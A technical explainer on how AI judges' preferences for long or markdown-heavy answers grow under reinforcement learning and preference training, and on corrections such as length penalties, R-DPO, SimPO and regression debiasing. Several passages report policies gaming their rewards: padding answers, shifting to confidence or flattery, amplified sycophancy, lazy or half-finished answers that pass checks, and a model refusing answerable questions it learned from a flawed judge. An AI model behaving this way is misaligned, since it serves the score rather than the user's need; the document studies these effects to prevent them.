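# Removing length and style effects from AI judge rewards before policy optimization

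## How a judge's preference for long or polished answers becomes a model's habit

An AI judge is a model that scores the answers of other models. Developers use these scores to compare chatbots and to train them. During training, the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge slightly favors long, confident-sounding or neatly bulleted answers, training makes those features more common, whether or not the answers get better. Features that can change while the substance stays the same are called surface cues, and their growth under training is called amplification. Several families of techniques try to remove the judge's preference from the score before training begins, and what they have to achieve depends on how a small preference grows.

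### Judges, reward models and policies

The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), sorts rewards by source: fixed rules, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the key; learned reward models; and language models acting as judges. Rules work well where an exact check exists, but there is none for proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers. In those cases, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), practitioners turn to learned rewards, which are fragile and pick up irrelevant features such as length.

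The term AI judge covers both prompted language models and reward models. A prompted judge reads a question, one or more answers and some instructions, then writes a verdict. A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. It learns from preference comparisons, which are pairs of answers with the better one labeled. The standard training method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r is the score. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so if A scores one point higher than B, it has about a 73% chance of winning.

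Judges also make errors that are not biases. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an error when a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell how good an answer is, and a bias when its verdict changes with something irrelevant while the answer's quality stays the same.

The model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference policy is the version that training starts from. Two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, raise the probability of high-scoring answers step by step. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores them relative to each other, so a group with identical scores provides no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this problem for different judging methods. In a recent training run described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning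 Model* (2026), the policy generated 16 answers per prompt and the judge compared neighboring answers in a ring, which took 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The developers added a term for the length of the model's reasoning to the reward from these comparisons.

Two simpler methods are best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one without any training, and DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

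### Why a small bonus grows large

Nobody lets the policy chase the score freely, because it would soon drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual brake is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and KL the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref). The number β sets the price of drift. A smaller β means harder optimization.

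This problem has an exact solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain, so the quantity r − β · log(π/π_ref) must be equal for all answers to a prompt. Rearranged, that gives the formula which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy reweights each of the reference policy's answers by the exponential of that answer's reward divided by β. Any bonus in the reward is therefore also divided by β, which is typically small.

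An example makes the sizes concrete. Suppose that answer lengths under the reference policy follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 200 tokens (word pieces) and a standard deviation of 60. The judge adds 0.002 points per token, length has nothing to do with quality, and β is 0.05. Each extra token then multiplies an answer's weight by exp(0.002/0.05) = exp(0.04), or about 1.04. Sixty extra tokens multiply it by 11. Multiplying a Gaussian curve by an exponential moves the curve sideways and leaves its width alone. The move equals the bonus per token times the variance, divided by β:

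0.002 × 3600 / 0.05 = 144 tokens.

The average answer grows from 200 tokens to 344. Fewer than one in a hundred answers from the reference policy were that long, and now half are longer.

The judge's preference is hard to detect. If two answers are equally good but one is 60 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.12 points higher, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means it wins 53% of the time. Someone checking this judge on a few hundred pairs could easily attribute that to chance.

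The KL penalty does not prevent this growth in length. At the optimum, the length bonus adds 0.288 points and the penalty for drift subtracts 0.144. Doubling β would halve the growth to 72 tokens, but it would also halve the pull toward better answers, because β divides the whole reward. A correction therefore has to reduce the length bonus without weakening the rest of the reward.

In real training, lengths are not Gaussian, bonuses level off, and PPO only approximates the optimum, but the direction of the effect does not depend on these details. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a different habit, agreeing with a user's false belief, but its theorem applies to any bounded feature of an answer. Under light optimization, the feature's average changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, measured on the reference policy's answers, divided by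 β (the inverse of the paper's β). This relationship is exact in the Gaussian example.

Because of the covariance, the spread of the reference policy's answer lengths matters as much as the judge's bonus. With a standard deviation of 30 tokens instead of 60, the same judge would lengthen answers by only 36 tokens. The covariance also means that a feature can grow without a bonus of its own. If longer answers from the reference policy also tend to have more bullet points, a bonus on length alone will increase the number of bullet points.

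When an answer either has a feature or lacks it, optimization multiplies the odds that the feature appears. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers use a list, lists are unrelated to quality, and the judge adds 0.1 points for one. With β at 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and lists appear in 65% of answers. If the reference policy never used lists, the optimized policy wouldn't either. Shapira and colleagues point out that under hard optimization even the average bonus can be misleading, because a few rare answers with very high scores can dominate the outcome. They derive a parallel result for best-of-N, where a larger N has a similar effect to a smaller β.

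A model can pick up even a narrow flaw in its judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts refused 98% of new questions of this kind. It had not forgotten the capitals, since it got 94% of them right when "I don't know" was blocked. Changing just those twelve verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. This flaw was a blind spot rather than a preference for length, but it shows how readily a policy generalizes from patterns in its scores.

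### Length gains in early training from human feedback

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave the classic diagnosis of the length problem in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO against reward models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (conversations, with machine-made labels). Answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

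Longer answers might have earned higher rewards because they were better. To separate length from quality, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each bin. Any improvement that remained could not come from a shift toward longer answers. The share of the reward gain that remained was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Length therefore accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD and a little under half on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

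The next experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. In comparisons judged by language models prompted to stand in for human annotators, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary training. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

Training for length evidently changed something besides length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons with an average of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may have liked long answers, but that preference alone cannot explain why the shorter answers won more often.

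The preference for longer answers grew at each stage. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of pairs. In the reward model trained on those data, length and score had a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The policy trained on that reward model more than doubled the length of its answers. Tripling β held the average length to 120 tokens but reduced the reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20.

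### How large the preferences are now

Those were small models, and judges have changed a good deal since. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five prompted judges between April and June 2025 on pairs of answers built so that a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score, which runs from −1 to +1, is the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue minus the share for the answer without it. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the answer with the cue wins 88% of the time.

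In the style test, a model answered 50 questions twice with the same content, once in markdown with headings, bullets and bold type, and once in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. In the verbosity test, each pair contained a short answer, 64 words on average, and an expanded version of about 178 words that was meant to add no new facts. Some expansions were shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each pair by which answer was actually longer.

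| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favor markdown, and three of those four prefer formatting more strongly than length. In a small check, two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that any gain in readability explains only part of the judges' preference. The human figure is rough, because one of the two readers was Soumik himself and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference was strongest in mathematics, coding and factual questions, where headings and lists might help, and weak in creative writing.

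The Gemini and Llama judges preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer unpadded ones. Claude's negative score is uncertain, because with 50 pairs and few ties the standard error is about 0.14. A second test paired full answers with the same answers cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges picked the full answer in at least 88% of the pairs. Even the judges that preferred padding can therefore recognize completeness, so it is hard to justify treating every preference for length as an error.

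The measured size of the bias also depends on the test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, for 21 judges on pairs written by different chatbots. No correlation reached 0.011. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.0025, though it scored +0.40 on Soumik's padded pairs. Answers by different chatbots differ in much besides length, so the correlation mixes the effect of length with the effects of those other differences, whereas padding isolates length. The padded pairs therefore seem better for predicting what a policy will do when it is free to add words.

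Some newer prompted judges seem to have almost no length bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimated a verbosity coefficient for each of fifteen judges and found several that were clearly positive, but only +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. Extra words can seem thorough or long-winded, though, so a test for padding should check whether a judge penalizes it as well as whether it rewards it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore padded the worse answer to catch judges that reward padding, and separately padded the better answer to catch those that penalize it.

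Reward models, which many training runs use, can also be swayed by length and formatting. Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer gained a cue and the better one lost it, then counted how many previously correct verdicts became wrong. Across seven reward models, a length cue overturned between 12.5% and 38% of those verdicts, and attractive formatting overturned between 20% and 50%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models instead penalize verbose answers.

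### Where a correction can enter, and how to tell whether it worked

Developers can correct for length and style in four places. The most direct is the score itself, where they can subtract a penalty for each token, divide by length, or estimate how much of the score comes from length and style and subtract that part. They can intervene earlier, in the reward model's training, by using separate outputs for quality and length or counterfactual pairs, which differ in length or style but not in quality. With a prompted judge, they can change the instructions, for instance by supplying a reference answer or a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt that the judge marks as met or not met. They can also choose different judges and average their scores, hoping that one judge's bias toward padding will cancel another's bias against it.

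Testing the corrected judge on fixed answers written before training, as reward-model benchmarks do, is convenient but may miss errors that appear after optimization. In the Gaussian example, the trained policy's typical answer has 344 tokens, a length that the reference policy almost never produced, and a correction fitted to ordinary answers may be wrong at that length. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that developers optimize against the corrected reward, with best-of-N or a short training run, and examine the resulting answers.

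Three measurements on those answers matter. The first is whether the targeted cue, in this case length, has stopped growing. A length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's after a statistical adjustment for length, can't show this because the adjustment removes the effect of that growth. The second is whether other cues have increased, including at least confidence and flattery for a length correction, since the policy may shift to one of them without improving quality (bias substitution). The third is the true reward, the quality the developers wanted, which experiments can only approximate with correctness checks, human ratings or independent judges. If answers return to 200 tokens and the other cues don't change, but fewer answers are correct, the correction has removed something readers needed. Measuring only length would make this overcorrection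 look like a success.

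## Penalizing length or dividing by it

The simplest correction subtracts a charge for every token from the judge's score:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ·|y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the price of one token. There is a good case for trying this first. It takes one line of code, needs no new preference data, and works with any judge that returns a score, including a closed one that nobody outside the company can retrain. Length is also easy to measure exactly, unlike flattery or confidence. And if the penalty turns out to be too strong, a developer can see its size in the formula and change it.

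In the Gaussian example above, the judge added 0.002 points per token, so a penalty with a λ of 0.002 cancels the length bonus completely. The average answer returns to 200 tokens while the incentive for better answers keeps its full strength, which raising β could not achieve.

### Choosing λ

Optimization amplifies an error in λ just as it amplifies the judge's bonus. In the example, a λ that is 0.0005 too low leaves the average answer 36 tokens too long. A λ of 0.004, twice the right value, cuts the average to 56 tokens. A smaller β also increases the effect of a wrong λ.

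A developer can choose λ by training with a few values and comparing the answers, or by tying it to the spread of the scores. Singhal and colleagues added (1 − |y|/N)·s to the reward, where N is a length that answers should not exceed and s is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. This amounts to setting λ to s/N, so the length penalty lowers the score of an N-token answer by one standard deviation.

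*LEASH* (2026) instead fixes a target length and adjusts λ during training, raising the penalty while answers exceed the target and lowering it while they are shorter. This removes the search for λ, but someone still has to choose the target. Two reasoning models trained this way, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, wrote 60% less reasoning on average and performed about as well as before.

A single λ can be right on average and still be wrong for particular prompts. Suppose the judge adds 0.003 points per token on requests for advice and 0.001 on factual questions. With λ set to the average, 0.002, advice still grows by 72 tokens and factual answers shrink by 72. The effect also depends on how much answers to a prompt vary in length. An uncorrected bonus of 0.0005 points per token adds 4 tokens when the standard deviation of length is 20 tokens, and 400 when it is 200.

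A more serious problem is that some prompts need long answers. If a complete proof takes 300 tokens more than a sketch, a λ of 0.002 subtracts an extra 0.6 points from the proof's reward. The sketch then gets the higher reward unless the judge scores the proof more than 0.6 points above it.

Fixed target lengths have the same problem. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) trained models toward budgets between 128 and 512 tokens. Average lengths moved toward the budget, but a single budget could split the answers into a short cluster and a long one, because it lengthened the answers to some prompts and shortened the answers to others. Quality was best at moderate penalty strengths and fell when the budget was enforced strictly.

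### Fixed penalties in PPO

Singhal and colleagues tested their penalty on the same three datasets as before. On two of them, WebGPT and Stack, training failed and the reward never rose. Variants such as penalizing only tokens past a threshold failed in similar ways, and stricter versions generally did worse.

On RLCD the penalty partly worked. With it, answers averaged 72 tokens, against 94 after ordinary PPO and 59 before training. The policy kept about three quarters of the reward gain with a little over a third of the added length. The simulated annotators still preferred the ordinary PPO model. They chose the penalized model in 44% of comparisons, up from 37% for the starting model. Some of the remaining gap may come from the annotators' bias toward long answers.

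It is unclear why the penalty worked only on RLCD. One possible reason is that the RLCD reward model was the most accurate of the three, with 80% accuracy on held-out preferences, compared with 70% for Stack and 61.5% for WebGPT. If a reward model has learned little besides length, there is little left to optimize once length is penalized.

A gentler change, rescaling the rewards in each batch to a standard mean and spread, did well on WebGPT. Answers shrank from 230 tokens to 128, and the annotators were almost evenly split between the two models. On RLCD, however, it won only 41% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues concluded that no strategy worked in all settings. A length penalty can also change the policy in ways that answer length doesn't show. In a GRPO run by Lamparth and colleagues, the penalty made the policy more confident.

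### Several meanings of length normalization

Dividing the judge's score by length, instead of subtracting a length penalty, is hard to justify when the judge is a reward model, because preference data determine only the differences between scores and leave the zero point arbitrary. If a 100-token answer scores 2 and a 200-token answer scores 3, the short answer wins per token, 0.02 to 0.015. Subtracting 5 from both scores changes no preference, but the scores per token become −0.03 and −0.01, and the long answer wins.

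In the research literature, "length normalization" usually means something else, and the term covers at least three operations with different effects.

**Averaging log-probabilities.** SimPO, a preference-training method that Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses no judge score during training. It scores an answer by how probable the policy finds it. The log-probability of an answer is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so long answers tend to have lower sums. SimPO divides the sum by the number of tokens:

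s(y) = (1/|y|) · log π(y|x).

Dividing can change which of two answers wins:

| | Tokens | Log-probability per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20 | −1.0 | −20 |
| Answer B | 50 | −0.6 | −30 |

By the sum, A wins. By the average, B wins, even though it is longer. SimPO's division therefore does not penalize long answers as such. Its loss for a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, as Gupta and colleagues write it out, is

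−log σ(β·s(y_w) − β·s(y_l) − γ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win, and β is here just a scale factor.

The example also shows how dividing by length can restrain it. Suppose the loss used sums, with β at 1 and no margin. If people preferred B, the preferred answer would trail by 10 points, and the loss would produce a large update to raise it. If they preferred A, it would already lead by 10 points, and the update would be close to zero. Updates would therefore come mainly from pairs in which the longer answer won. With averages, the gap is only 0.4 points in either direction, so both kinds of pair contribute.

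**Subtracting a length term inside DPO.** Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, carried the per-token charge over to DPO, which has no separate reward to subtract it from. Their method, R-DPO, starts from the penalized reward r − α|y|, where α plays the role of λ. With this reward in the formula for the best policy, solving for r gives β·log(π/π_ref) + α|y|, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the shared term and leaves the ordinary DPO loss with one addition:

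−log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + α|y_w| − α|y_l|).

Adding the length term changes how much each pair affects training. With α at 0.01 and a length difference of 50 tokens, a pair in which the shorter answer won starts with about 1.6 times the weight of a pair in which the longer answer won, because the length term already accounts for part of the longer answer's win.

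**Averaging over tokens in the reinforcement learning loss.** Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, which can make answers longer regardless of the judge's preferences. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) works through the case of wrong answers, which have a negative advantage (a reward below the group's average). With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives −0.01 per token and one of 500 tokens only −0.002, so the loss discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. According to the paper, this happens only when the group also contains a correct answer, since otherwise all the advantages are zero. For correct answers, the same division favors short ones. A developer who sees answers growing under GRPO should rule out this effect before blaming the judge.

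### What R-DPO and SimPO did to policies

The preference data that Park and colleagues used only slightly favored longer answers. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet after ordinary DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. R-DPO kept lengths much closer to those of the starting model.

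To measure quality, Park and colleagues sampled 256 answers per setting and had GPT-4 compare them with the preferred answers in the data. At matched lengths, R-DPO with a small β had a win rate almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO with a large β. This is evidence that a penalty controls length with less loss of quality than weaker optimization does, as the formula predicts. It doesn't show the effect of adding the penalty and changing nothing else.

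The summaries look worse on that question. Lamparth and colleagues read the results at β = 0.05 as showing a fall in win rate from about 0.56 without a penalty to about 0.45 and 0.44 with the two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues call the decrease on summaries slight and not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one is significant. With 256 samples per setting, a gap of 0.11 is about two and a half standard errors, which favors Lamparth and colleagues' estimate. But each setting was trained only once, so some of the gap could be chance variation between training runs. GPT-4 may also have preferred longer summaries for their length, and the experiment can't separate that effect from lost content.

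The dialogue results were better. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The penalized run kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO exploits length early and then fails to learn subtler features.

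The penalty did not remove the length preference the model had learned. On answers from the dataset, DPO's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), had little or no correlation with length, and under a strong penalty the correlation turned negative. But on answers the trained policies wrote, length still explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance, which a check on the dataset alone would have missed.

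Results on larger models are mixed. Lamparth and colleagues point to an independent re-implementation of R-DPO on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, where answers became shorter but the length-controlled win rate stayed flat or fell. Gupta and colleagues compiled length-controlled win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's:

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | REFA-Dynamic |
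|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 25.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 49.7 |

R-DPO scores close to DPO, while SimPO gains 3.8 to 6.4 points. That gain can't all be attributed to dividing by length, because SimPO also drops the reference policy and adds the margin.

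Two other methods target length bias that may come from DPO itself. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms that can add up to a large value. SamPO (Lu et al., 2024) compares equal numbers of sampled tokens from the two answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the likelihood of the longer answer enters the loss, and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter with better performance, especially in reasoning. If DPO adds its own length preference, removing the judge's length preference from the training labels will not be enough.

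### The truncation shortcut

Gupta and colleagues argue that dividing by length, as SimPO does, gives the model a shortcut. Later tokens in a coherent text tend to be easier to predict, so the average log-probability rises with length. Training has to lower the score of rejected answers, and the model can do this either by learning what makes them bad or by ending them early, since shorter answers have a lower average. Gupta and colleagues call this the URSLA shortcut, after their conjecture about uncertainty and length.

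Their direct evidence is a plot showing that, for two base models, uncertainty per token falls as answers get longer. The plot supports the premise but doesn't measure how often a trained model cuts answers off. The mechanism is also less direct than it sounds, because the rejected answers in a preference dataset have fixed lengths and the loss can only change the probability the model assigns to them.

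Their remedy, part of the REFA method in the table, penalizes the probability of the token that ends an answer, in proportion to how far the answer falls short of the longest one for the same prompt. A stronger penalty lengthened a Mistral model's answers, and a moderate one gave the best balance of length and quality. This is what one would expect if the model had been stopping too early. REFA-Dynamic's lead over SimPO is weaker evidence, because REFA-Dynamic also learns from several answers per prompt instead of pairs.

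### Penalties that wait for a correct answer

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have revived interest in length penalties because every extra token costs money. On mathematics and similar tasks, a program can check the final answer, so the reward can penalize length only when the answer is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the basic form, in which a correct answer receives 1 − λ|y|, where |y| is the response length, and a wrong one receives 0. If λ is small enough, even a long correct answer scores higher than a short wrong one.

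Such models may be able to write less without losing accuracy. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,204 tokens on the problems it solved in a mathematics benchmark and 10,436 on those it failed. Much of that gap probably arises because hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reduces this confound by ranking several answers to each question by length. Accuracy typically rose with length at first and then fell, although for one model on one dataset the shortest answers were the most accurate. Some reasoning is therefore unnecessary, but the amount varies with the model and the questions.

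*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared penalizing length only in correct answers with a length reward for all answers. The restricted version produced more accurate and shorter answers. According to the paper, rewarding brevity in all answers makes a short wrong answer look about as good as a long correct one.

The basic form can still lower accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* traces part of the problem to how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose two correct answers have length penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 and two wrong ones have none. The average penalty is 0.1 across the group but 0.2 among the correct answers. Both correct answers therefore lose 0.1 more than they would if training compared their lengths only with each other. The rest of the problem comes from using a constant λ, which does not adjust for difficulty.

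Several methods make the penalty depend on how well the model is doing:

- *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) switches the penalty on only when the share of correct answers in a group passes a threshold, and strengthens it as that share rises. It measures excess length from the shortest correct answer in the group.
- *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also limits the length reward to problems that the model mostly solves. Answers became much shorter and accuracy hardly changed, but the experimenters had picked the shortest-answering version of the model whose validation score fell by no more than one point, which partly guarantees that result.
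- *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a term of the form α/|y|^γ, which flattens out as answers grow. With γ at 1, going from 200 to 300 tokens costs 70 times as much as going from 2,000 to 2,100.
- *Correct, Concise and Complete* charges only for tokens that come after the first correct answer, so the model can take as long as it needs to get there.

Pressure to be brief can still change how a model answers. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) warns that length limits can favor ambiguous or half-finished answers that happen to pass the check. It scores wrong answers at −1 instead of 0, so that a guess has a positive expected reward only if it is more likely right than wrong. A LessWrong post, *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, reports more laziness and shortcuts in two small models after training on mathematics with a length penalty, though its writers found nothing too concerning. The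 models' written reasoning also became more faithful, in that it more often mentioned the use of a hint.

For open-ended answers, where an AI judge supplies the reward, no program can check which answers are correct. A developer could apply the length penalty only to answers above some judge score, but if the judge is biased toward length, padded answers would pass that threshold more easily and good short answers might not pass it.

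## Estimating the length and style effect and subtracting it

With a per-token penalty, someone has to pick λ. But a judge's scores already contain evidence of how much it rewards length, so a developer could measure that amount and subtract it. Several corrections do this by treating the bias as a separate term:

score = quality + effect of length or style.

The estimate adapts to each judge and the scale of its scores, and it can be nonlinear, whereas a penalty is linear. A judge without a bias should get almost no correction. The length and style effect is hard to separate from answer quality because good answers are often longer too.

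### Adjusting leaderboards for length and style

The idea comes from evaluation. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, a wordier model could climb the ranking without improving. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which fits a logistic regression to GPT-4's verdicts. The modeled probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

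The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a few huge differences can't dominate the fit. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

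Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds. If its answers are typically one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.4, length accounts for 0.4 · tanh(1), or about 0.30. If we ignore the instruction term, subtracting the length effect leaves 0.10, a win rate of about 53%.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's win rate changes when its prompt asks for brief or detailed answers. By their measure, the regression reduced this change from 27.9% to 11.0%.

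Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, has a similar adjustment called style control. It adds four regressors to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models: the differences in token count and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It divides each difference by the pair's total, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens give 200/400, or 0.5, before standardization. Because the voters are people, style control removes a human preference, and that preference may be partly justified.

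Neither regression can serve as a reward, because both adjust a system's average result, whereas training needs a score for each answer. Huang and colleagues point out that the AlpacaEval version also requires the identity of the model that wrote the answer and of the instruction it responds to.

### Fitting a curve to the rewards

Huang and colleagues carried the idea over to individual rewards. They assume that a reward model's score has the form

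r(x,y) = r*(x,y) + b(|y|),

where r* is the corrected reward and b is an unknown function of length. The simplest estimate of b at a given length is the average score of all answers of roughly that length. Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters average 2.0 points and answers of about 2,000 characters average 3.5. A long answer that scores 3.8 beats a short one that scores 2.6. Relative to other answers of their length, however, the long one is only 0.3 points above average and the short one 0.6, so after the correction the short answer wins.

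Averaging works only if the range of lengths is wide enough to contain many answers and narrow enough for b to be nearly constant within it. Local regression relaxes this requirement. At each length it fits a straight line to the nearby answers, giving closer ones more weight, then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. If r̂ is the resulting curve, the corrected difference between two answers is

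r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − [r̂(|y₁|) − r̂(|y₂|)].

The method needs no human labels or retraining. Fitting it to 300,000 scored answers took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred answers were enough for a useful fit.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, local regression on length raised the average score of 33 reward models by 2.93 points. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character raised it by a little over 2, and applying the penalty before the regression raised it by 3.11. With regression alone, five of the 33 models got worse, by about a point at most. Regression reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty reduced it to 0.21. Regression on a count of headings, lists and bold passages instead of length raised the average benchmark score by 1.86 points.

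The fixed penalty did worse partly because reward models use different scales. In a separate test on AlpacaEval answers, the penalty did not change one reward model's ranking and made another's agree less with human votes.

To test the corrected rewards in training, Huang and colleagues took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them, and used the best and worst as a preference pair for DPO. They did this with two policies and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM.

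| Policy and reward model | Length-controlled win rate: uncorrected / penalty / regression | Characters per answer: before DPO / uncorrected / penalty / regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8 / 50.0 / 51.4 | 1967 / 2404 / 1989 / 1867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0 / 48.4 / 50.5 | 1967 / 2438 / 1996 / 1858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8 / 67.5 / 69.5 | 1521 / 2365 / 1491 / 1798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2 / 66.3 / 70.5 | 1521 / 2106 / 1426 / 1780 |

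Regression beat the uncorrected reward by 7 to 10 points, but the crude penalty alone achieved 40% to 90% of that gain. Eight other benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, science and instruction following, and their scores don't depend on a judge's preference for length. DPO lowered the average score on these benchmarks in every run. Policies trained with the regression scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher on them than policies trained with the uncorrected reward, so the shorter answers did not reduce performance further.

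The same method can correct a prompted judge that compares two answers, if the judge gives a probability. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Huang and colleagues convert GPT-4's probability p into a score difference, log(p/(1 − p)), and predict that difference from the gap in length. If GPT-4 gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being better, the score difference is 1.39. If pairs with that gap in length average 0.9, subtracting that average leaves 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% chance. The correction raised the correlation between GPT-4's rankings of 184 models and an early-2024 Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.927 to 0.974. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had nearly the same correlation, 0.975.

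### When the curve includes more than bias

All of this relies on the strong assumption that two answers have the same expected quality whatever their lengths. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes some of that difference in quality, and subtracting the curve removes it from the reward. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a constant that scales the correction down, but choosing the constant raises much of the same problem as choosing λ.

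Subtracting the estimated effect can overcorrect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied local regression to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. Before the correction, FsfairX picked the correct answer 88% of the time when it was the more stylish one and 50% when it was the plainer one. After the correction, the figures were 60% and 80%. The preference for stylish answers had become a preference for plain ones, and overall accuracy stayed at 71%. On RewardBench, the same correction raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%.

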